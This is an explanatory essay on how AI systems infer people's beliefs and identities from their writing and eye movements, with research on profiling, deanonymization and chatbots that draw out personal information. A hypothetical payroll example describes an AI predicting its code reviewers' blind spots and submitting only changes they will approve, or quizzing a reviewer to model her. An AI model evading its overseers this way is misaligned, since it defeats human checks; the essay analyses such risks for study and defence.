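# How AI infers people's beliefs from their behavior, and what that means for privacy and oversight

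## Beliefs, overseers and independence

Belief inference means estimating what a person thinks is true from what they do. People do this all the time, and AI systems can do it too, using the comments someone writes, where they look or the options they pick. This raises a privacy problem, because the estimate may reveal something the person never told anyone. It raises a separate oversight problem when the person's job is to check an AI system, because an estimate of their beliefs also helps predict what they will let through.

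At a hypothetical payroll software company, an AI system writes code changes, and three reviewers, Ruth, Imran and Petra, check each one before it reaches customers. A change goes through if at least two of them approve it. Through the review tool, the system can see the reviewers' comments on earlier changes, a log of the files each of them opened, and all their past verdicts. The company gave it access so that it could fix the problems raised in the comments, not to study the reviewers. The log and past verdicts came with the same permissions.

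Anyone who read those records would notice a few habits. Ruth writes at length about error messages but has never commented on the outside library that rounds tax amounts. Imran does not open configuration files. Petra usually gives her verdict about an hour after Ruth, and it usually matches Ruth's.

### What the records can give away

*Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), describes belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. On the usual account, beliefs are united by their role in producing action: someone who believes a claim tends to act as if it were true. Behavior is therefore evidence of belief, but it is often inconclusive because actions also depend on other things, such as what the person wants. In the entry's example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. An onlooker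 who doesn't know what she wants can conclude very little about what she thinks is in the fridge. Imran's unopened configuration files pose the same difficulty. He may believe that configuration changes are harmless, but he may also be short of time, or think that Petra covers them. Applying Bayes' rule to choices is the formal way to weigh such explanations.

People hold many beliefs without thinking about them as they work. Ruth's trust in the tax library is probably one of these standing beliefs. It may even be a tacit belief, one she has never considered but would agree to if somebody raised it. A system could therefore infer a belief that Ruth has never put into words. Beliefs also come in degrees, which formal models write as a number from 0 (certain the claim is false) to 1 (certain it is true).

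Knowledge requires more than belief. On the traditional analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a person knows a claim when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. A lucky guess fails the last condition. Few philosophers now think the three conditions are enough, because of cases like one from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, in which people looking for water walk toward a mirage and happen to find water there under a rock. For checking payroll code, it is enough to define knowledge roughly as true belief with good grounds. If the tax library rounds half-cents the wrong way, Ruth does not know that it rounds correctly, however sure she is, and her false belief will keep her from checking.

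Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to others and to predict their behavior from them. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, uses the term for AI systems in much the same sense. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, describes the standard test of whether children can predict what someone with a false belief will do. Jill puts a toy in a drawer and goes away, and the toy is moved to a cupboard before she returns. The child is then asked where Jill will look for it. To answer "the drawer" rather than "the cupboard", the child has to keep track of what Jill thinks, separately from where the toy is. The case of Ruth and the tax library is similar, because a system can find the rounding fault by examining the code alone but needs information about Ruth to predict that she will pass over it.

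A user model is a system's representation of the person it is dealing with. It can be a file of notes that anyone with access can open, or a pattern of activity inside a language model that nobody can read without special tools. *PrivacyReasoner* (2026) describes a program that deliberately builds a model of an individual from that person's old comments, with one stage that extracts beliefs and another that writes synthetic comments in the person's place. Many user models are harmless and useful. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of someone who asks for help with a tax return, where a good answer depends on whether they want to find an adviser, complete the return themselves or learn how filing works.

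A system carries out an inference attack when it derives something a person did not disclose from data they did disclose or could not help producing. The term comes from database security. Suppose a manager may see department totals but no individual salaries. The manager asks for the total for a department of eleven people, $572,000, and then for the total without one of them, $520,000. The rules allow both questions, but the difference between the answers is that person's salary, $52,000. Inferring what Imran thinks from the files he opens works similarly, but uses probability instead of subtraction. Imran can choose what to write in a comment, but he can hardly review code without opening files.

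Ruth, Imran and Petra are overseers, people whose judgment serves as a check on a system or another party. Auditors, judges and the raters who score a model's answers during training are overseers too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines an overseer of AI as someone deliberately assigned to monitor a system and intervene when the risks call for it. It treats overseer as a role, so one person can be both a user and an overseer, and a system can learn about her from both. If Ruth asks the AI system she oversees for help with her own code in the morning, it can use what she types to model her as a reviewer in the afternoon.

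### Four steps from signal to harm

Between a line in a log and a failed review there are four steps:

1. **Infer an attribute.** From Ruth's comments, the system estimates that she trained as an accountant.
2. **Infer a belief.** The system estimates that Ruth thinks the tax library rounds correctly.
3. **Predict a verdict.** The system estimates that Ruth will approve a change that relies on the library.
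4. **Influence a verdict.** Because of something the system does, Ruth approves a change that she would otherwise have rejected.

Evidence that AI can infer demographic facts about people doesn't show that it can infer their beliefs. Many accountants distrust rounding code, but a system that assigns Ruth the average opinion of accountants has learned nothing about what she herself thinks. Nguyen's survey treats the inference of demographic facts as something language models already do, but says only that it might extend to beliefs and preferences as theory of mind advances.

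A belief also does not determine a verdict. Ruth may trust the library and still reject the change because it is too long to follow. And predicting verdicts successfully does not show that a system has worked out what anyone thinks. If Ruth approves 80 changes in every 100, a program that always answers "approve" will be right 80 times without representing any of her beliefs.

Showing that the system influenced Ruth requires different evidence from showing that it can predict her verdicts. Someone has to compare her verdicts on work of the same quality when the system uses its estimate and when it does not. Influence can also occur without prediction. A confident, well-written explanation might sway all three reviewers even if the system had no user model. Street's proposals for research similarly distinguish whether language models infer a user's state of mind, whether they adapt their output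 to it, and when such adaptation helps or harms the user.

### Independent of whom?

A judgment is independent if the party being judged has not shaped it and the overseer has not copied it from other overseers. A reviewer can meet one condition without meeting the other. Petra, who waits for Ruth's verdict and repeats it, may ignore everything the AI system writes, so that her judgment is independent of the system but not of Ruth. If the three reviewers instead worked in separate buildings and never spoke, the system could still send each of them an explanation of the change that suits that reviewer's views. It would then have influenced all three verdicts, even though no reviewer had copied another.

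Copying matters because the company is paying for three chances to catch a fault, and Petra's copy adds no new chance. The more often panel members miss the same faults, the less the panel gains from its size. This can happen without copying, for instance because they all took the same training course.

Accountants have detailed written rules on independence from the party being judged. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a short guide from the International Federation of Accountants, explains that people cannot rely on an auditor's report unless they are confident that nothing compromised the auditor's judgment. The code, from the profession's international ethics board (IESBA, 2025), defines independence of mind as a state of mind that lets a person reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. It sorts the threats into five categories: self-interest, self-review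 (relying on one's own or one's firm's earlier work without properly evaluating it), advocacy for the client, familiarity and intimidation. It covers dependence on colleagues elsewhere, in a list of biases that includes groupthink.

### Why prediction can be enough

All five of those threats change what the auditor concludes, through money, loyalty or fear. None of them covers a client who has learned the auditor's routine and can predict it. Even familiarity, which sounds close, concerns an auditor who has grown too sympathetic to the client.

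Such a client can defeat an audit without contacting or pressuring the auditor. Suppose that faults in payroll code come in ten equally common kinds, and that Ruth always catches eight of them. If the system's faults fall at random, she stops 80% of them. Now suppose the system drafts several versions of each change and submits one that it predicts she will approve. If its predictions are good, the only faults that reach her are of the two kinds she misses, so she stops none. Ruth is as careful as before, but her 80% rate depended on the mix of faults she received, and the system has changed that mix.

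The damage occurs in monitoring, which Gaube and colleagues treat as signal detection, the task of picking out cues that something is wrong. The overseer needs access to the relevant cues, and then has to notice them and interpret them correctly. A system with a good model of Ruth can get the error messages right, since she reads those, and leave the rounding as it is.

Auditors have a rule against this in their fraud standard. *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, requires auditors to build some unpredictability into the type, timing and extent of their procedures, because insiders who know the usual procedures may be better able to conceal fraud. Its suggestions include visiting a location unannounced, changing the expected timing of tests and testing balances not considered material. The revised standard applies to audits of periods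 beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

An independent judge is meant to keep the party being judged from settling the result. If the system can select, change by change, what Ruth will approve, it has gone a long way toward settling it. Ruth still has independence of mind as accountants define it, since nothing has influenced her thinking. One could therefore say she has lost only her effectiveness, but that loss defeats the purpose of having an independent judge. A prediction of her verdicts does no damage unless the party being judged can use it before submitting its work. Even a perfect forecast would leave the review unchanged if it stayed in a researcher's drawer.

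### An exposed belief and a broken check

The privacy harm can occur even when the review works well. Suppose Imran writes warm comments on the code for union dues and opens those files more often than his work requires. The system infers that he supports a union drive at the company, and his manager reads this in a summary of reviewer activity. His reviews are as good as ever and the payroll code is no less safe, but his manager has learned something he had told nobody. He could suffer even if the inference were wrong, because a manager who mistakes him for a union supporter may treat him just as badly. *PrivacyReasoner* warns of false inferences about users' beliefs as well as of privacy violations.

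The check can also fail when nobody's privacy is at stake. Ruth might, for example, have posted her review checklist on the company's internal site so that colleagues know what she will ask for, with rounding not on it. If a system uses the list and takes care only over the items on it, it has used nothing that Ruth wanted to keep private. Changing the checklist without notice might repair the review, though deleting every record about her would not, but the change would do nothing for Imran. Nguyen's survey likewise lists privacy and deception as separate risks.

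### How to read the measurements

Evidence on any of the four steps is usually a score, which means little until it is compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing. Chance is 50% with two equally likely answers and 25% with four. A score well below chance is also informative. For example, a child who says "the cupboard" every time in Jill's test is always wrong, and so cannot be guessing.

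Suppose that someone tests three programs on 100 of Ruth's past verdicts, 80 approvals and 20 rejections.

| What the program uses | Approvals right (of 80) | Rejections right (of 20) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; always answers "approve" | 80 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Length of the change | 68 | 9 | 77% | 65% |
| Length of the change and Ruth's past comments | 72 | 10 | 82% | 70% |

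The program with Ruth's comments barely beats the one that approves everything on plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy corrects for the uneven numbers of approvals and rejections by averaging the success rates on each. The program with her comments gets 90% of approvals and 50% of rejections right, which averages to 70%. The program that approves everything gets 100% and 0%, which averages to 50%, the chance level.

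Comparing the score with chance overstates how much Ruth's comments reveal. The baseline should be the score reachable without them, and the length of the change alone is enough to reach 65%. The comments therefore add only 5 points, rather than the 20 points measured against chance. Those 5 points come from correctly predicting a net four more approvals and one more rejection, which could easily be luck.

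Many programs produce a graded score, such as an estimated chance of rejection, and someone must choose the cutoff above which a score counts as a predicted rejection. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. Pairing each of the 20 rejected changes with each of the 80 approved ones makes 1,600 pairs, and AUROC is the fraction in which the rejected change has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If the count is 1,200, the AUROC is 1,200 / 1,600, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

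Neither figure directly measures how useful the program would be for getting work past Ruth. That depends on how often she rejects the changes it predicts she will approve. The bottom row of the table shows 82 such changes, of which she approved 72 and rejected 10. If her future verdicts resembled her past ones, she would reject about 12% of the changes from a system that submitted only this kind, down from 20%.

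## Inferring beliefs and identity from text

Ruth's comments are the only records the payroll company keeps on her that are in her own words. From such text, language models can now infer facts such as where a writer lives almost as well as a careful human reader, and at far lower cost. They are much worse at inferring what a writer thinks about a particular question, which a system would need to know to predict Ruth's verdicts from her opinions.

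### From a comment to a guess

Suppose a pseudonymous forum user writes, "Bank holiday Monday, so BACS goes in Thursday or nobody gets paid. Twenty years of this and head office still thinks the software does it." The user doesn't state a place, job or age, but the post gives clues to all three. British employers use BACS to pay wages into bank accounts, which suggests the user works in Britain. Someone who submits the pay run probably works in payroll, and someone who has done it for twenty years is unlikely to be under 35. The last sentence also hints that the user believes payroll software needs more supervision than managers think.

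Each cue shifts the odds. Suppose one in ten forum users is British, and "BACS" appears in one in 200 British posts but only one in 20,000 posts by everyone else. The odds that a post's writer is British start at 1 to 9. Because the word is 100 times as common in British posts, seeing it raises the odds to 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%. Seeing "bank holiday" as well raises the probability further, but by less than it would on its own, because the same people tend to use both terms.

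A language model need not do this sum explicitly. Training on huge amounts of text leaves it with associations between words and kinds of people, and these do similar work. An attacker therefore doesn't have to collect labeled examples and train a classifier first. (Whether a model forms such guesses when nobody asks for them is a separate question, which researchers study with probes of its internal activations.)

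Cues in writing style also help show that two texts have the same author. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) groups its cues as lexical, syntactic, readability, semantic and overall style, which includes traits such as formality and sarcasm. Ordinary software can calculate the lexical, syntactic and readability measures, and a language model supplies the rest.

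Researchers score the guesses by comparing them with known answers. Top-1 accuracy is how often the model's first guess is right, and top-3 accuracy is how often any of its three best guesses is right. If the writer lives in Leeds and the model guesses Manchester, then Leeds, then London, the answer is wrong under top-1 but right under top-3. Top-3 is lenient for attributes with only two or three possible values, since three different guesses always include the right one. Free-text answers can also be partly right. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) awards 1 point for a precise answer, 0.5 for a less precise one and 0 for a wrong one, so "northern England" might earn half a point. A second language model does the grading.

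Nobody can look up whether the writer distrusts payroll software, so tests of belief inference need people who have stated their views somewhere the model has no access to.

### Facts about the writer

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the historical starting point, tested nine language models on 520 real Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. In an example modeled on that data, a user complains about being stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver.

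The models had to guess age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% right on the first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. Its first guesses were most accurate on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and least accurate on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%, from only 40 cases). The researchers estimated that using the models cost a hundredth as much as human labelers would and took a 240th of the time.

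The researchers produced the "known answers" in this test by reading every profile and noting what they could work out. They could see which Reddit forum each comment came from and search the web for the harder cases, but the models could do neither. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on attributes the researchers could identify. It doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would be right about a randomly chosen Reddit user, because many users may have given nothing away.

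In that experiment, people had already gathered the text and chosen which attributes to infer. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, AutoProfiler, that automates those steps too. It uses four language-model agents. One plans, one fetches a user's posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal details and rates its confidence in each, and one removes duplicates and resolves contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts remain. Du and colleagues compared AutoProfiler with the earlier method on SynthPAI, a collection of comments by 300 invented users whose attributes are known.

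| Attribute | Method of Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 | Same method, GPT-5 | AutoProfiler, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Education | 73.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |
| Location | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Occupation | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Place of birth | 88.0% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 79.2% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Sex | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

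The newer model alone adds 0.4 to 4.5 points. Splitting the work among agents adds a further 2.5 to 19.3 points, and for every attribute this gain is larger than the gain from the newer model.

Results were similar for real accounts. On Twitter, after software had masked names, places and numbers, 89% to 91% of the attributes that AutoProfiler inferred with GPT-5 were correct. Du and colleagues checked the attributes of academics by hand against their web pages, but relied on information from GPT-4 for public figures. The percentage also covers only the attributes the system reported, not those it missed, and some of these people's posts may have been in GPT-5's training data. With GPT-4, a profile took about 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour for a human profiler, and cost about a fiftieth as much.

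Automated profiling gets about eight or nine in ten basic facts right for people who post a lot. GPT-5 is no longer the strongest model, and a newer one would presumably do a little better.

Nearly everything on these lists is a fact about the person's life, as are the health problems and family history that AutoProfiler also picks up.

### Politics, stances and worries about privacy

Party allegiance is partly a fact about a person and partly a belief. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats by what they write on other subjects. They used 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had won approval in either r/Conservative or r/democrats. They measured performance with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores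 for the two parties. The Republican F1 score, for example, combines the share of the model's "Republican" labels that are right with the share of actual Republicans it finds. Guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.5.

Using only non-political text, GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. Much of this came from combining several texts by the same user. On single non-political texts from Reddit it scored only 0.606, and the score rose when the researchers took a majority vote over the texts on which the model had reported the highest confidence. On single texts of all kinds, GPT-4o scored only slightly higher than conventional classifiers trained for the task, with 0.647 against 0.612 on Debate.org and 0.624 against 0.579 on Reddit. Comments on religion, science and health revealed more than comments on sports, fashion or music, and names such as Taylor Swift and Tesla now work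 as political cues.

The Reddit users are probably easier to classify than most voters, since Lee and colleagues picked people whom fellow partisans had applauded. Knowing which of two parties someone supports also gives only a coarse picture of their beliefs. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) gets closer to individual beliefs by using the positions people took in debates on particular questions. Open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) predicted these positions better when given either the person's demographics or their earlier stances than when given neither, and in most cases did best with both.

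Accuracy falls sharply when the question is specific and has many possible answers. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,499 predictions about 500 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. A model reads a user's past comments and a new discussion the user joined, then predicts which stance the user took. There were about six stances to choose from on average, so a random guess would be right roughly one time in six. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was right 28% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was right about 27% of the time when it produced several answers and chose the most consistent one.

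The predictions stayed poor even with extra computation. When Zhao and colleagues drew four answers from Gemini Flash, the answers contained only 1.29 different stances on average, and in about two thirds of cases none matched the user's. When they made the model produce more varied answers, the right stance appeared 73% of the time, but the model picked it in only 35% of those cases, not much better than choosing one of four at random. Training on real comments made Qwen better at imitating comments but worse at predicting stances, with accuracy falling to 19.5%. The models could generate plausible opinions for a Hacker News user but were poor at identifying which one a particular user held.

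Some methods brought modest gains. Taking the consensus of several Qwen answers worked better than taking a single answer. Reinforcement learning that rewarded Qwen for naming the right stance raised its accuracy on a validation set from 21.4% to 25.4%, with most of the gain in the first half of training. Zhao and colleagues also compared each old comment separately with every available stance, gave little weight to irrelevant comments, and combined the result with the model's own scores for the stances. This raised Qwen's macro F1 from 19.27 to 21.83 out of 100.

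*PrivacyReasoner* models a Hacker News user from old comments and predicts which of 14 privacy concerns, such as data leakage or lack of informed consent, the user will raise about a new story. A language-model judge labels the concerns in the comment the program generates and in the user's real comment. The macro F1 is 0.473, compared with 0.335 with no information about the user and 0.403 with the user sorted into one of five privacy types.

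A simpler program that only finds and summarizes the user's most relevant old comments scores 0.449. The old comments alone therefore account for 0.114 of the 0.138 gained over using no information about the user. Organizing them into beliefs and filtering those for relevance adds the other 0.024. Scores also rise as the history grows from 25 comments to 500, though by less and less. For a reviewer like Ruth, a long archive of comments on closely similar work may thus be a greater privacy risk than any sophisticated model of her beliefs.

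These studies largely do not test whether AI can infer expertise. Occupation and education only roughly indicate what someone knows. An accountant's job title, for example, doesn't show which kinds of rounding error she would recognize.

### Chatbots that ask

All of this uses text that people had already written, but a chatbot can also ask for more. Staab and colleagues simulated this with two copies of GPT-4. One chatted pleasantly while trying to learn the other's location, age and sex, which the other had been told not to reveal. Over 224 conversations, the questioner was right 59.2% of the time, though that average includes 67.9% on sex, where random guessing would be right about half the time.

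Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran the experiment on people. They randomly assigned 502 participants to one of 12 chatbots, made by combining three open-weight models with four sets of instructions:

- The benign chatbot had ordinary instructions.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information at every turn.
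- The user-benefit chatbot answered the participant's request and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot did that too, but also offered sympathy, short stories of other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

Participants thought the study was about what chatting with an AI is like. They learned its real purpose afterwards and could then withdraw their data. A program counted the personal details in each conversation, and its counts agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 60.

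Every kind of malicious chatbot drew more personal information from participants than the benign one did. More than 90% of participants who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something personal, compared with 24% of those given a form that offered a more personalized chat in return for optional details. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, but participants rated them as riskier and more often admitted to giving them false answers. The researchers could confirm that 40 participants gave false details, and 33 of those had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot.

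The reciprocal chatbot collected less information than those two and more than the benign one. Participants trusted it about as much as the benign one and were no more likely to report lying to it. It may well be the best choice for an attacker who wants accurate information without raising suspicion.

People mostly revealed details such as their age, hobbies and country, so the experiment is again evidence about personal facts. Zhan and colleagues did not try to draw out professional opinions, but an AI system under review could easily try. While explaining a change, it could ask Ruth whether she has used the tax library before, and she would probably see nothing odd in the question.

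### From a pseudonym to a name

Text can also reveal a writer's identity without their consent. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match pseudonymous accounts to people. In their main test, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts among 89,000 Hacker News users. The researchers knew the true matches because these people had linked their Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test.

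The method has four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. **Search.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and finds the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks the pick.
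4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model states its confidence, and the attacker discards every match below a chosen cutoff.

Recall is the share of people with a true match whom the attack correctly identifies, and precision is the share of its guesses that are right. A stricter cutoff raises precision but lowers recall, so the two need to be reported together. At 90% precision, the attack had a recall of 68.3% with 1,000 candidate accounts and 55.2% with all 89,000. With the full pool, that means it matched about 545 of the 987 people correctly and about 60 wrongly, and made no guess for about 380. An older technique, which compares lists of employers, cities and programming languages, had a recall of 0.1%.

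Lermen and colleagues also let an AI agent search the open web, starting from an anonymized description of the person. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, again at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 each. It also apparently named nine of 33 scientists who had discussed their research in interviews that Anthropic published with identifying details partly removed. The researchers had to judge these nine matches themselves.

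People who advertise their LinkedIn page are likely to be easier to find than people who are hiding. The main test favored the attacker in another way too, since everyone sought was somewhere in the pool. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens otherwise:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people sought who are in the pool, R is recall, W is the rate of wrong matches for people in the pool, and F is the rate of wrong matches for people outside it. With invented values of R = 50%, W = 5% and F = 5%, precision is 0.50 / 0.55, or 91%, if everyone sought is in the pool, but 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%, if only one in ten is. A stricter cutoff can restore precision but lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues tested an attack on Reddit histories that they had split in two. They estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the attack could still find 9%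 of those who had one at 90% precision.

### Reviewers protected only by anonymity

Scientific peer review is often close to the favorable case for an attacker. Large conferences commonly require people who submit papers to review other submissions, so the writer of an anonymous review often has a paper in the same pool. After a software fault revealed the identities behind more than 10,000 submissions during the 2026 cycle of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, there were reports of attempts to harass, intimidate and bribe reviewers.

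Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, asked how well an attacker could identify an anonymous reviewer without any such leak. Their program compares a review with each submitted paper's title and abstract, and with its authors' replies to their own reviewers. It ranks the papers by how likely the reviewer is to have written them. Wang and Luo tested it on 298 reviews from a platform where reviewers sign their names, after removing the names.

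With a median of 414 candidate papers, the program put the reviewer's own paper first for 34.6% of reviews, compared with 0.5% for a random ranking. When GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, made the final comparisons, the figure was 56.4%. The program did better using only the content of the review, which reflects what the reviewer knows and works on, than using only the style (28.9% against 24.8%). It still put the right paper first for 20.5% of reviews after an AI had heavily paraphrased them.

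Rates could be lower at real conferences, which have thousands of submissions and where a whole team usually writes the author replies. A paper also has several authors, so a match gives the attacker a short list of people. That is enough for someone who wants to pressure a reviewer, but it can also lead them to harm the wrong person, because at a rate of 34.6%, about two in three first choices are papers by somebody else.

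An attacker can also link anonymous reviews written by the same person. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, collected 147,367 ICLR reviews from 2023 to 2025 and ran a knockout contest to find those by the same author as a given review. Software first selects the 2,000 most similar reviews. A language model then evaluates them in groups of ten, keeping the two most likely matches from each group, and repeats this until no more than 20 remain. The final ranking combines five such contests, each with different random groupings.

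The top five retrieved reviews included another by the same person in seven of 25 test cases (28%), and the top 20 did in about 44%. These rates are high for so large a pool, but they come from a small sample of nine reviewers, who told the researchers which of the retrieved reviews were their own. Even if all 25 cases were independent, the true rate for the top five could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 48%.

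*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that very short scientific texts contain signs of authorship that language models can use but human reviewers cannot reliably detect.

Linked reviews show what the same reviewer praised, missed and objected to. A party that only wants to get work approved needs that history, not the reviewer's name, which linking doesn't reveal. The stance results suggest that such a history would predict a new opinion only modestly well. Reviews of similar work may predict the next review better than scattered forum comments predict the next argument, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhang and Zhang tested that.

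Hiding the reviewers' names at the payroll company would achieve very little. There are only three of them, so a random guess is right a third of the time, and Ruth is the only one who writes at length about error messages.

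## Inferring knowledge from eye movements

Ruth has much less control over where her eyes go while she reads than over what she writes. Suppose the payroll company gave its reviewers screens with built-in eye trackers, and the AI system could read the recordings. If the recordings showed which parts of a change Ruth had failed to understand, they would be more useful to the system for getting faults past her than her written opinions are. In experiments so far, gaze has revealed very little about whether a reader understood a text, but much more about what the reader was looking for.

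### How eyes move over a text

A reader's eyes move along a line in a series of stops and jumps. *Automatic Gaze Analysis* (Ghosh, Dhall and colleagues, 2021) describes the stops, called fixations, and the jumps, called saccades, which typically last 10 to 100 milliseconds. The eyes have to jump because vision is sharp only in a small area at its center and falls off within a few degrees. Readers also skip some words and go back to reread others. An eye tracker records where the eyes stopped, in what order and for how long.

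How long a reader spends on a word depends in large part on the word itself. Readers spend longer on words that are long, rare or hard to predict. A word's surprisal is −log₂(p) bits, where p is its probability given the words before it. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (2024) reports that each extra bit adds roughly the same amount of reading time. Halving a word's probability adds one bit, so a drop from 1/512 to 1/1,024 slows a reader about as much as a drop from 1/2 to 1/4.

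This makes a long pause hard to interpret. If Ruth stops at "ROUND_HALF_EVEN", the name of a rounding rule, she may be confused, checking it carefully, or just reading a long and unusual word. Rereading is also ambiguous, because both confused and careful readers do it.

### From a gaze record to a guess

Researchers handle the ambiguity statistically. They record many people reading, ask each of them a question about the text, and train a model to tell the recordings that preceded right answers from those that preceded wrong ones. Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *LEXIC*, describe a model small enough to follow step by step:

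1. Each fixation becomes four numbers: its duration, the size of the pupil, and the horizontal and vertical position of the gaze.
2. The program adds the length of the word the reader was looking at and how common that word is, so that the model can allow for their effects on reading time.
3. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time while keeping a running summary, goes through the fixations in both directions. A typical passage has about 113 of them.
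4. The program condenses the summaries into 256 numbers, and a small classifier turns those into a score for how likely the reader is to answer correctly.

The score reflects how closely a recording resembles those of people who answered correctly. It is not a direct measurement of understanding.

Larger models also take the text and the question as input. In one, MAG-QEye, a language model processes the words while the gaze data adjust its internal representation of each word. A word the reader dwelt on can therefore affect the model's output differently from one the reader skipped.

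### Separating the reader from the question

Most of the evidence on comprehension comes from recordings that Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) describe in *OneStop*. They recorded the eye movements of 360 adult native English speakers reading Guardian articles, for 152 hours in total. Each person read 54 paragraphs and answered one multiple-choice question after each, without being able to go back to the text. Half of them saw the question before the paragraph, so they were looking for particular information, while the other half read normally and saw the question only afterwards. Each of the 162 paragraphs had three possible questions, for a total of 486, and the participants gave 19,440 answers.

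Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, tried to predict each of those answers from one person's gaze over one paragraph. In ordinary reading, people answered correctly 81.2% of the time, so the researchers used balanced accuracy. They ran three tests of whether a model's predictions generalize:

- **New reader:** the training data included other people reading the same paragraph, but nothing from this reader.
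- **New text:** the training data included this reader on other articles, but nobody reading this paragraph.
- **Both new:** the training data included neither.

They also trained a language model, RoBERTa, on the paragraphs and questions without any gaze data. The table gives balanced accuracy for ordinary reading.

| Model | New reader | New text | Both new | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze only (logistic regression) | 50.8% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
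| Text only (RoBERTa) | 63.1% | 54.8% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| Gaze and text (MAG-QEye) | 64.1% | 54.8% | 53.8% | 59.2% |

MAG-QEye had the best overall score, 9.2 points above chance. But the text-only model scored 8.7 points above chance with no information about how the person had read the paragraph. It could do this because some questions are harder than others, so the next reader is more likely to get a question wrong if many earlier readers did. This is why the text-only model did best when its training data included the same questions.

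The remaining half point was not statistically significant. With the question shown in advance, the best model scored 58.0%, against 57.1% for text alone. Shubi and colleagues compared four versions of their new models with the text-only baseline in eight settings. Two of the 32 comparisons showed a significant gain at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two.

Gaze helped somewhat more with a harder task, predicting which of the four answers a person would choose. Of the three wrong answers, one misstated the relevant information, one drew on a different part of the paragraph, and one had no support in the text. On new texts in ordinary reading, the text-only model scored 25.3%, barely above chance (25%), while the best model with gaze scored 29.4%. Several of the gains were significant. Gaze therefore seems to carry a little information about how a reader went wrong, but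 most of the predictions are still wrong.

These results weaken earlier claims that gaze reveals comprehension. Shubi and colleagues knew of no previous work that had used such a text-only baseline. Without one, a model that beat chance might have been detecting difficult text rather than confused readers. It could do that from eye movements alone, because difficult passages tend to slow everyone down. Many earlier studies also tested models on readers and texts that were both in the training data, and accuracy tended to fall to chance when researchers held out either or both. The samples were also small. For example, a 2014 study by Copeland and colleagues had 39 readers and 18 questions.

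Shubi and colleagues leave open why gaze adds so little. The models may use the recordings badly, there may be too few wrong answers to learn from, or eye movements may not contain the information.

### More tasks and a smaller model

*EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to seven tasks and six collections of recordings, and adds reading speed as another baseline. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) uses the same baseline because measuring reading speed doesn't require an eye tracker. The table gives AUROC for the tasks with two possible answers, averaged over repeated splits of the data.

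| What the model predicts | Reading speed | Text only | Best model with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer (OneStop, English) | 0.496 | 0.611 | 0.629 |
| Right answer (SB-SAT, English) | 0.508 | 0.559 | 0.574 |
| Right answer (PoTeC, German) | 0.519 | 0.563 | 0.590 |
| Correct judgment of a claim | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Expertise in the text's subject | 0.604 | 0.620 | 0.645 |
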